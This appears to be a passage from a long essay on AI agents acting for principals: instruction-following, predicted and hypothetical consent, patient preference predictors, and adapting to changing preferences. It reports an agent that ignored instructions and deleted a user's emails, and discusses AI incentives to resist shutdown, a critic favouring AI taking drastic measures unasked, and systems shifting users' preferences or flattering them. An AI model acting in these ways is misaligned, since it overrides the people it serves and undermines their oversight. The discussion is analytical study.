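Instructions also show who is responsible, which is a practical reason to follow them even if the service account is right. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.8 Act of Agent is Act of Principal*, whatever an agent does within the scope of its authority counts as the principal's act. If the agent refuses the blender on the owner's orders, the customer can complain to her. If it acts on a prediction, the owner can say that she never made the decision, and the company that built the model can say that it only copied her. A clear record of who decided is more important with software, because a human assistant who overspends may have to pay the difference, but software has no money, so somebody else must pay.

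Instructions also let the principal correct the agent. The owner's order about the blender may be the first sign that she has changed her policy on regulars, or that the model is wrong. An agent that overrules her whenever its model disagrees will ignore the orders that could correct the model. If the agent obeys a mistaken order, the owner has one unhappy customer, but if it overrules her because its model is wrong, it may repeat the error with every similar customer until somebody stops it, which also takes an order. Desai and Riedl mention a security researcher at Meta whose agent, OpenClaw, ignored her instructions about archiving email and deleted messages.

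### Instruction-following as an alignment target

AI researchers have a similar debate in online forums about what developers should train much more capable systems to do. One proposal is to train them to follow their principals' instructions instead of acting on their own understanding of human values. Supporters think this is easier to achieve and would let principals tell a system to stop, to be honest about its plans, or to check what they meant before it acts. They also argue that customers will pay for an AI that does what they want, but not for one devoted to humanity as a whole. Some doubt that human values are a coherent target, because people with different experiences develop different values.

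An AI whose strongest aim is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. If developers instead made following the next instruction its main aim, it would have a reason to resist being shut down, since it would receive no instructions afterwards. One supporter suggests ranking the AI's aims, with shutting down on command first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task last, but admits that this is clumsy.

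The system would also have to know whose instructions count. Users can still trick language models into following instructions the models should refuse, and it is unclear what a system should do if its principals disagree or die. Legitimate principals can also give foolish or malicious orders. A bad order about refunds does little damage, but someone with a very powerful AI could order it to seize power before a rival does, so some supporters want only a few people to control such systems.

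Critics doubt that an AI that follows instructions can make up for a lack of wisdom in the people instructing it. Someone who dislikes bad news can tell an AI to be truthful and still ignore what it reports. One critic expects that protecting the world from dangerous AI will require drastic, unpopular measures, and leans towards an AI with good values that would take them without asking permission.

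This is the service argument on a much larger scale, and it has the same problem as the blender prediction. Other people can't easily tell whether an AI is overruling them because it knows better or because its model is wrong. Some supporters of instruction-following accept that good values would be the better target in the end, but see it as a safer stage in which people could use AI to work out how to get there.

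A principal could also instruct an AI to do whatever it judges best. The owner might say, "Decide refunds as you think I'd want on reflection, even if I tell you otherwise on a Friday evening." The agent could then refund the blender even after she told it to refuse, because she had permitted it to act on its prediction.

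## Consent: given, predicted and hypothetical

When the owner tells the agent to decide refunds as she would want on reflection, she consents to delegation, which lets the agent decide a whole class of requests without her saying how each should come out. Consent to an act covers a single case, as when she reads the claim for the blender and tells the agent to pay. Consent to being modelled lets someone fit a model to her log, her emails or her medical records. Giving one kind of consent doesn't imply giving the others. She might let the agent apply her stated rule but forbid it to study her past decisions, or let it study them only to draft replies for her to check.

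Predicted consent is a forecast that the owner would say yes. If the forecast is right, the agent has found hypothetical consent, which a person would give if asked but has not given. Her answer can depend on when she is asked. She would refuse the blender refund on Friday evening but might allow it on Saturday. In law, predicted consent can't supply actual authority, which depends on what she has expressed. Whether it can make an act morally permissible is a separate dispute that is much older than AI agents.

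### Dworkin's objection and Enoch's reply

The philosopher John Rawls defended principles of justice as those that people would agree to under fair conditions. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) explains why the same seems true of consent. Consenting means using a power, such as the power to let someone borrow your car, and a power has no effect until its holder uses it.

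A further objection is that hypothetical consent has no work to do. Applied to a refund, it runs:

1. The agent may pay because the owner would consent.
2. She would consent because the customer's goodwill is worth more than the money.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the agent may pay because of the goodwill, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

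Enoch answers both objections with examples of patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. One refuses because he is afraid of needles, and another because she is a Christian Scientist and her religion rejects the treatment. If the man faints, the main obstacle to treating him is gone. But a doctor who gives the Christian Scientist a transfusion after she faints still acts against a commitment she regards as part of who she is. The man may well wish he didn't have his fear, whereas she wants to keep her commitment and act on it.

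The Christian Scientist's hypothetical refusal also gives the doctor a reason to hold back that the patient's religion does not. The doctor need not believe in Christian Science. A Jehovah's Witness who would refuse on different grounds would have the same claim, since both patients would be refusing out of a deep commitment of their own. So the argument about goodwill fails here, because the patient's reasons for refusing are not the doctor's reasons for holding back.

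Enoch concludes that people value consent for at least two reasons, nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation means that a person's life fits the commitments they identify with. Sovereignty means that they have the last say over what is theirs to decide, which a dictatorship would deny them even if its laws happened to suit everyone's deepest commitments. In Enoch's example, a daughter worried about her father's health won't pass him the salt. He has no deep commitment to salt, but it is his dinner, so she should hand it over once he insists. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but not sovereignty, because once a person has made a decision that is theirs to make, what they would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant.

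A fitted model can therefore serve nonalienation at most, and a model of past choices doesn't do that very reliably. A record of two refused transfusions looks the same whether the patient refused out of fear or faith. Enoch also considers a Christian Scientist who would give in and ask for the transfusion if he were conscious. His predicted consent favors the transfusion but his commitment rules it out, and Enoch finds no clear answer. The owner's ban on exceptions for regulars raises the same conflict, since a model fitted to her log predicts that she would give in and allow one.

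A more accurate model wouldn't resolve the concern about sovereignty. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. An agent could be certain he would say yes and still wrong him by acting on that prediction. The owner's instruction to decide refunds "as I'd want on reflection" is different because she exercised her sovereignty in giving it, so the agent uses the model to carry out a decision she actually made.

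### Deciding for patients who cannot be asked

The case for predicted consent is strongest when nobody can ask the person. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

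In many countries, the person who decides for S, called a surrogate, should choose as S would if she could. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question, what S would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors ought to follow that decision. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they test surrogates' predictions on imagined cases. They ask patients whether they would want, say, a ventilator after a severe stroke, and separately ask each surrogate to guess the patient's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports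 that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand made no significant difference to accuracy.

A raw percentage can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices, just as it does for digital twins. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered imagined strokes, and the surrogates matched the patients' answers 76.5% of the time. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, ranged from −.02 to .18 across the scenarios.

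Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey a large sample of people about their treatment preferences in imagined situations, and about characteristics such as age, religion and education. A statistical model would then predict from a patient's characteristics what she would most likely want. This is a model of many people, and it could be right about S using only facts about which groups she belongs to.

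Critics see that as a failure to respect her. In the strictest version of this view, people deciding for S should use only the reasons, values and evidence she would have used herself. She might want feeding to stop because of her beliefs about dignity, but she is unlikely to want it stopped because women of her age and education tend to. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* also objects to basing such decisions on correlations with race, age or socioeconomic status.

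### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues proposed their personalised version, the P4, to meet this objection. Developers would take a large language model and train it further on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. They could give the medical material more weight by repeating it in the training data. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strongly she holds each preference. In the case of S, the P4 might predict that she would want feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

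A P4 probably doesn't draw only on the patient, because its underlying model has already learned from everybody else. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warned that it could fall back on the views most common in that earlier training. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that this is a technical problem for experiments to settle. The problem is real, though, because digital twins closely resemble the language model behind them.

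Starke and Jox also argue that respecting a patient requires understanding her reasons, which means knowing her for a long time. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment even if nobody knows why. A P4 could also provide evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. His family could then judge how much the email should count.

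*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma that applies to that example. If the email exists, the family can read it in its original context and doesn't need a prediction. Without such evidence, the model will produce something plausible that tells them little about him. Earp and colleagues note that a P4 could search far more material than any relative could read or remember. That is a good answer for a tool that finds emails, but a weaker one for a tool that reports only a conclusion.

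Sharadin asks which emails and posts the training should include. The 2024 proposal also lists five versions of the P4, and developers could build each one in several ways, with different results. If one version predicts that S would want feeding and another predicts that she would not, somebody else has to choose between them, and S's autonomy can't justify that choice unless she left some guidance.

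Earp and colleagues want patients to agree in advance to being modelled where possible, and a surrogate to agree otherwise. But a patient might want doctors to know her wishes and still hate the idea of a machine reading her letters to find them. A P4 is supposed to predict preferences of this kind too, yet it can't predict whether she would have agreed to its training until it has been trained.

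### Tests of accuracy and attitudes

Starke and Jox later helped build a predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used Swiss survey data on 1,811 people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another added what a health record would probably contain, and a third used richer information about preferences. All three predicted better than the people's own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6% on cases held out from training. The comparison is fair because the partners faced the same question. The study doesn't test the P4, because its models learned from survey answers rather than from people's writing.

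The form of the model matters as well as the data. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney, but this improved predictions of the person's other decisions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. The examples contained enough information about the person, but the language models didn't use it.

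No test can show that a predictor was right about S. If she dies, nobody can ask her, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability, and comparing the results with those of surrogates. They argue that a P4 can be useful without being certain, because surrogates are not certain either.

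Families seem to welcome predictions of a patient's preferences but want to keep control of the decisions. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. Many thought surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Earlier research had found strong support among patients, which leaves open whose wishes about using a predictor should prevail when patients and surrogates disagree.

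People also accept a tool that informs a decision more readily than one that makes it. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* surveyed 21 members of hospitals' patient and family councils about medical AI in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, they agreed that AI has a role in healthcare (4.29) and rejected letting it make treatment decisions on its own (1.38). They were mostly white and highly educated, so other patients might answer differently.

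### When the principal is awake

If an adult can make her own decisions, doctors should ask her whether she accepts a transfusion, even if they have a predictor that has never been wrong. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, argues that accounts of patient choice focus on the act of choosing and overlook the value of having the opportunity to choose. An agent that correctly predicts its principal's answer and acts on it without asking gives her the result she wanted but takes away that opportunity.

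Unlike an unconscious person, the shop owner can be asked for most of the day, even when she is busy. If she doesn't want to hear about every refund, she can delegate them. Predicted consent becomes more relevant when she is out of reach, the matter can't wait and she has said nothing about it. Suppose she is on a long flight when a customer who is moving abroad that evening brings back a faulty toaster, and neither her rule nor her instructions cover the case. Paying the refund because she would surely agree is then at least defensible. The blender is different because she has already refused that refund, and her refusal still holds while she is asleep.

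Even when the agent can't reach her, delaying may serve her better than deciding for her. In another of Enoch's examples, a bystander knows that a bridge is unsafe but doesn't share a language with the person about to cross it. The bystander may hold the person back, but only because an interpreter can't arrive in time. Similarly, the agent can hold the refund open until her plane lands.

A model can also help to obtain the principal's actual consent. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 draft a patient's advance instructions while she can still edit and approve them. *Beyond presumed autonomy* proposes that people first consent to using a P4 and later check that the resulting living will matches their wishes. In the shop, the agent could list the refunds it expects the owner to approve and let her strike some out. All these proposals assume that people can tell whether a predicted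 preference is one they hold.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for doubt. Fifteen people in Singapore trained an AI proxy to decide about resuscitation. They told it what they valued and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life, then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness. In each scenario, they made their own choice before seeing the proxy's recommendation and its reasons.

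They endorsed 65 of the 75 recommendations (87%), but only 56 of the 75 (75%) matched the choice they had just made. In the other nine cases they endorsed, the proxy recommended the opposite of their choice, and they said its answer was what they would want. They therefore sided with the proxy in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted them. Its reasons may have helped them think, or a fluent explanation may have talked them out of their own view. Either way, the 87% partly reflects the proxy's influence on them, so only the 75% shows how well it had predicted their choices.

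Participants also disagreed about what such a proxy should do. Some wanted it to draw out their values or teach them through simulated cases. Others imagined a legal proxy that would defend their wishes if relatives quarrelled, or one that could decide only with a human's signature.

### People who helped design their own agents

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied what happens when people take a larger part in building the model. Twelve people in Britain helped design agents that would represent them on household energy. They were chosen to differ in age, gender, use of AI and access to technology such as solar panels. Most had no settled views on household energy, so the study is a good place to look for the influence that Sim and colleagues noticed.

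Each participant first answered a survey about their values, personality, home and family. GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of them in the second person, which they corrected in an interview planned to last an hour. Many toned it down. One man described as environmentally responsible said that "whether I really am is another matter". Participants then answered three test questions about energy and compared their answers with the agent's. Where the two differed significantly, software revised the description using what the participant had said, and the agent tried again. Participants and agents then separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

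Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. Yet on the new scenarios, some agents chose the same side as their person on every question, while others almost never did. The agents did best where people mostly agreed with one another, so the personal details in the descriptions contributed least to these successes. They did worse where people's views were divided, which is where a personal agent would have been most useful.

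The agents' errors formed a pattern. Some participants said they neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but the agents always took a side, often strongly. One proposal was to slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents wrote about benefits to the grid. The interviews had not covered cars, and agents that lacked details tended to rely on the person's "core values".

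No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. People take general statements as personal when someone presents them that way, as with horoscopes. They like things they helped to make and flattering descriptions of themselves. Participants also saw the agent fail mainly on questions where they could then help to repair it. Some came to prefer the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds to match it.

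The study gives stronger evidence of a gap between trust and performance than it does that taking part caused it. It had no comparison group of people who received a finished agent without helping to design it, and such people might have trusted it just as much. With 12 participants, the numbers are only illustrative. People's answers about unfamiliar subjects also vary from day to day, so some mismatches may not be the agent's errors. But ordinary variation would not explain why the agents were skewed in one direction on the cars.

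### Approving a model one cannot inspect

Early in their interviews, all participants preferred an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission. For later uses of their agents, most were content to give general consent, be told about each use and be able to opt out. This is a sensible form of delegation, but it relies on people noticing when to object, and some participants wanted an agent because they found energy tariffs tedious.

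Consent normally counts as informed only if the person understands what they are agreeing to. Fell's participants could read their agent's full description but could not see how GPT-5 would use it. Someone who approves the sentence "you care about fairness" has not thereby approved the step from fairness to a discount tariff for poorer households. The agents kept taking that step until someone told them not to.

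An agent's explanations are weak evidence of how it decides. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave four language models two medical cases, with and without statements of what the patient valued. The models always acknowledged those values and nearly always said the values had influenced their advice. But their ratings of how aggressive the treatment should be changed by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale, and not always in the direction the patient's values implied. Small changes may sometimes be right, but the models acknowledged the values whether their advice changed a lot or a little.

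Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues against the usual view that ignorance or false belief makes a decision less autonomous. If he is right, the owner's approval of a model she misunderstands is still her own decision. That would protect her sovereignty but not secure nonalienation, since the agent could still make choices she would disown. A company that let her overrate its model would also have wronged her, even if her consent was valid.

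People can give informed consent to a fitted model without inspecting it fully, as long as they know what it may do, how often it goes wrong and how to stop it. They consent to surgery on the same basis without knowing how the anaesthetic works, and hire assistants whose minds they can't read. Fell's participants didn't know the error rate when they gave their verdict, and three test questions reveal little about it. An agent that gets a quarter of new cases wrong has a 42% chance (.75³) of passing all three, even if nobody repairs it along the way.

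The owner could learn more by deciding some new requests before she sees the agent's answers, so that its reasons can't sway her. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time has less than a 5% chance of matching her on 29 requests in a row, so 29 straight matches would be fair evidence that its error rate is below 10%. The requests would have to be a random sample of those the agent will decide, since she would learn little from easy ones like the broken kettle.

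## Adaptation: when the principal or the circumstances change

If an agent matches its owner on 29 requests in a row, its model fits her current decisions on the requests she gets now, but it can still go wrong later. A single case may involve a fact that the model doesn't include, such as a forged receipt. That requires one exception, and the model remains as good as it was. A new kind of case may also come up, such as the shop's first product recall, and the agent then needs data that the log doesn't contain. Or the owner may come to want something different, as she did when she ended exceptions for regulars. This is worse than the other two because it makes some of the old data misleading.

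### One fact that overrides the formula

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of an unforeseen fact. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, and the professor has broken a leg too rarely for anyone to have estimated a weight for it. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula tonight and return to it once he can walk.

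The shop had a broken-leg case when the owner refused a regular she had seen take the kettle off the shelf. People who gather their own information seem to notice such facts fairly often. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C, the lens model's measure of what a judge knows that a linear model misses, averaged .13 when people had to work out the cues themselves and .03 when researchers supplied them.

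Overriding a formula whenever there seems to be a good reason can make decisions worse, because real broken-leg facts are rare and apparent ones are common. Suppose a formula decides 90 of 100 requests correctly, and two of its ten mistakes involve a broken-leg fact. Someone who overrides it in only those two cases gets 92 right. If they also override three of the other 98, for reasons that have no bearing on the right answer, they can expect to get about 89.5 right, fewer than the formula gets on its own.

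People do tend to override models too much. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people benefited from an accurate model's forecasts but could not improve on them, and often made them worse with adjustments. It also relays advice to discourage small adjustments, which saves time without reducing accuracy. That advice would still allow an adjustment for the professor's broken leg, which lowers the chance of a cinema trip from 90% to almost nothing.

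An AI agent may also fail to recognise when new information, such as a broken leg, changes what its principal is likely to do. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories much like Meehl's. In one, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day. Months later they mention breaking a leg at basketball, but say nothing about cycling. *STALE* then asked each assistant directly whether the user still cycled to work, requested a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and requested a commuting plan for the week.

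The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of these probes across 400 stories. In stories like the cyclist's, where a change in one part of life undermines a belief about another, it recognised the change 69% of the time when asked directly. It gave a suitable plan 55% of the time, but challenged a request's false assumption only 14% of the time. Systems often failed even when they had found the new information. One memory system retrieved it for 77.5% of the requests that contained a false assumption, but 99% of its answers to those requests were wrong.

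Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that identifies which stored beliefs each new piece of information invalidates. With the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Much of the failure therefore came from how the systems handled their memories, which developers can change without waiting for a better model.

### New kinds of case

A regression returns a score for any request, even one unlike any in the log. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle as a fire hazard, and a stranger brings one back on day 100 with a receipt. The formula fitted to the owner's eight invented requests takes off 6.7 points for the delay and gives a score of 2, so the agent refuses. Nothing in the score shows that the owner has never decided a recall.

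Hardy and colleagues studied the similar problem of predicting outcomes in a new population without any outcome data for it. In their example, an ice-cream company can forecast sales at its New England shops and is about to open its first shop abroad. An expert picks a New England shop that seems informative and adjusts the model's forecast for that shop to suit the new country. Once the expert has made enough estimates, the company fits a new model to them and uses that model for its forecasts. This is judgmental bootstrapping with help from an old model, and the new model can use columns that the old one lacked.

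To test the method, they asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature for each month in three cities. One city was in the United States, one was elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one was in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Some participants could first choose a large American city and see a model's temperatures for it. The researchers then fitted a smooth yearly curve to each person's 12 estimates. The average errors, in degrees Fahrenheit, were roughly:

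| City to predict | Unaided estimates | Estimates made with the American model | Curve fitted to those aided estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.5 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Elsewhere in the north | 15.9 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Southern hemisphere | 17.9 | 15.9 | 14.6 |

The old model helped most where the new city resembled the old ones, and bootstrapping helped most where it didn't. We can't infer much about anyone's policy from the gain from bootstrapping, though, because averaging people's estimates for neighbouring months worked about as well as fitting the curve. The improvement seems to come from temperatures changing smoothly over the year.

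The experiment also suggests that people should override a model when it fits the case poorly and they know enough to correct it. For American cities, participants would have done better copying the temperatures they were shown. For southern cities, adjustments made little difference on average, but those made by the most knowledgeable tenth of participants, who were presumably more likely to know that January is summer in Sydney, greatly reduced the error. The same group's adjustments slightly worsened the forecasts for American cities.

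Suppose the shop owner starts selling second-hand phones. Her agent could show her how the old formula scores similar returns, ask her to score a few dozen invented phone returns, and fit a new model with a column for battery condition. But Hardy and colleagues checked people's estimates against real temperatures, and the agent has no correct scores for phone returns to check the owner's against. The new model would copy her first guesses about a trade she has just entered, and she may revise them within weeks.

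### When the principal changes her mind

Suppose the owner has refunded regulars without receipts in 180 of 200 past cases, somewhat more than in the first example, and then stops. A simple model estimates the chance of a refund from these counts. It starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every possible chance as equally likely before seeing any data. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary refund and one imaginary refusal to the log. After n refusals in a row, its estimate is

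181/(202 + n)

After ten refusals the estimate is 85%, and after 50 it is still 72%. It first falls below half at the 161st refusal.

A model can adapt faster by giving old cases less weight. Suppose each new case reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%. The latest case counts as 1, the one before it as .9, the one before that as .81, and so on, so the weights add up to about 10. Just before the owner changes their mind, refunds make up about 9 of that 10. After n refusals they make up 9 × .9ⁿ, which falls below 5, half the total, at the sixth refusal, so the model switches.

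Forgetting has a price, because an estimate with these weights is only as reliable as one from about 19 equally weighted cases. (That figure is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.) Other discounts strike the balance differently:

| Discount per new case | Refusals before the model switches | Equally weighted cases it is worth | Typical error when the true chance is 90% |
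|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 200 | 2 points |
| 1% | 53 | 152 | 2 points |
| 5% | 12 | 39 | 5 points |
| 10% | 6 | 19 | 7 points |
| 20% | 3 | 9 | 10 points |

By Dawes's guideline of 15 or 20 cases per cue, nineteen cases would support a regression with only one cue, and the owner's formula has three. A model that quickly discounts old cases is also easily skewed by a few unusual new ones. Six refusals on one Friday evening when the owner was tired would switch its predictions just as surely as a new policy would.

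The owner can avoid all this by telling the agent one sentence, "No more exceptions for regulars." An agent that follows this rule changes its decisions starting with the next request and keeps everything else it learned from the 200 cases.

Language models don't always adapt when a principal's preferences change, but being told about the change helps them a great deal. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests models on six-month chat histories generated for 360 simulated users whose preferences changed after events in their lives. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then wants direct advice. She mentions the job but not the new preference. All 25 models in the main test picked the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers. The best model got 52.8% of the five-option questions right.

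The researchers also tested two newer models on 200 questions, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points, but GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong. The questions are harder than ordinary ones because Li and colleagues kept only those that five models got wrong without the history. But when three people read the conversation about the event in 60 cases, the majority inferred the intended new preference in 87% of them.

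How an agent stores preferences also affects how well it adapts when they change. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a simulated user who goes off spicy food and pork. A memory system that kept rewriting its summary crossed out both old preferences, while one that retrieved records by their similarity to the request had no way to rank the outdated ones lower. *TransMem* (2026) describes a system that records which preference replaced which, so the model doesn't have to infer the change from two conflicting notes.

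### What the log contains once the agent decides

The calculation above assumed that the owner was still making decisions. Once she hands all refunds to the agent, she adds no more decisions to the log. If she then changes her mind, even a model that needs only six refusals to adapt won't have them.

The problem gets worse if the log includes the agent's own decisions as though the owner had made them. Suppose the agent pays the next 200 regulars and the model that counts all cases equally is then refitted. Its estimate rises from 90% to 95%, even though the new cases contain no information about the owner, and she would now have to refuse 361 requests, instead of 161, to change its prediction.

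An agent's choices may also differ from the principal's in a consistent direction. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), AI agents repeatedly chose between two pages that a user had already shown a liking for. Their choices leaned more towards what many other people like than random selections from the same user's preferences did. The effect was small, and over two and a half times larger for an agent that knew nothing about the user than for a personalised one. But if a model keeps learning from such choices, even a small effect could build up.

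The owner can keep some evidence coming in by deciding a random sample of requests herself. If she decides one in 20, the model with the 10% discount will have received six refusals after about 120 requests. She could also correct the agent whenever she disagrees with a decision, but only if she hears about it.

### How an agent can change what its principal wants

The agent itself may cause some of the changes in its principal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how ordinary training can encourage this. In their example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and a believer rates each one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, then showing him theories for H steps is worth

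−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

by the ratings he gives at the time. The total is positive from the third step, so a system that maximises those ratings and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Nobody has to give it the aim of converting people, because a converted Bob simply gives higher ratings.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can make one irreversible switch from one set of preferences to another. If the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a short-sighted system would choose clickbait, which gets a good rating at once but annoys people later.

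Another remedy is to judge everything by what Bob wanted at the start. This protects him if he starts as a sceptic. But if the system learned his preferences when he was already a believer, it will keep him one, and will try to win him back if he starts to doubt. Asking him again may not help, since a believer will ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight standards for judging a system's actions, including these:

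| Standard | Main problem |
|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| What the person wants at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| What the person wanted at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| What the person would have come to want without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on those preferences |
| What every version of the person would accept as no worse than having no system | May leave the system nothing it is allowed to do |

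All eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be very useful. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

A regression that scores refunds isn't rewarded for changing the owner's preferences, but an agent trained on users' ratings over many weeks might be. If owners gave higher ratings after reading thank-you notes from customers, training could favour agents that put those notes first and left out the suspicious claims. An owner who read such reports for a year might become more generous, and a model fitted to her later decisions would treat that generosity as her own preference.

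Contact with an AI can change people's preferences even when nobody designs it to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After a five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

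These people may have changed their preferences because they learned something, since they found the AI more supportive than they had expected. Such a change isn't necessarily a corruption. But whom they talked to was random, and a model fitted to their later choices wouldn't show that.

Personalisation can increase an assistant's influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose AI used personal context moved their rankings closer to the AI's. They reported feeling more influenced, yet they rated the AI no differently. A company relying on satisfaction scores would therefore have missed the effect.

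Assistants with memory can also entrench what a person already thinks. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students, then asked several models for advice about personal conflicts and checked whether they criticised the user's conduct at all. Giving the model a profile based on the student's chats increased uncritical answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems make models defer to users' mistaken beliefs more than the full chat history does, and links much of the increase to the step that extracts memories from the chats. An agent with this kind of memory might tell the shop owner that her harshness towards one group is reasonable, and so help to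 preserve the bias it had learned from her.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in one step. The shift is hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person would have changed without the system, and nobody can observe that for a single shop owner. A company with many users could estimate the average effect by switching a feature on for some of them at random, much as Shi and colleagues assigned partners.

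### Stale rules and unannounced changes

Stated rules go out of date too. Perhaps the owner wrote "within 30 days" because her supplier took goods back for 30 days, and the supplier now allows 60. She may not think of the rule again until a customer complains about it. If the agent turns such customers away without telling her, she won't get that reminder, just as a fitted model stops receiving her new decisions.

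Li and colleagues offer some evidence of how quickly preferences can change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people repeatedly described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise, since people's ratings also vary when nothing has happened. Still, an instruction someone gave before such an event could be wrong two weeks later, and the person might never think to withdraw it.

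A principal's statements can also conflict with each other. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An agent that follows her stated instructions still has to choose between these two. Always following the latest instruction is simple, but it makes her first one useless in the situation she gave it for.

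A fitted model can detect a change that the principal has not announced and may not have noticed. If the owner keeps stepping in to refuse regulars, a model that discounts old cases will adjust within six decisions, while a written exception for regulars would stay in force until she remembered to delete it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests this ability using records of people's online activity. On questions about expired preferences, the best system, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, scored 79.9% but relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

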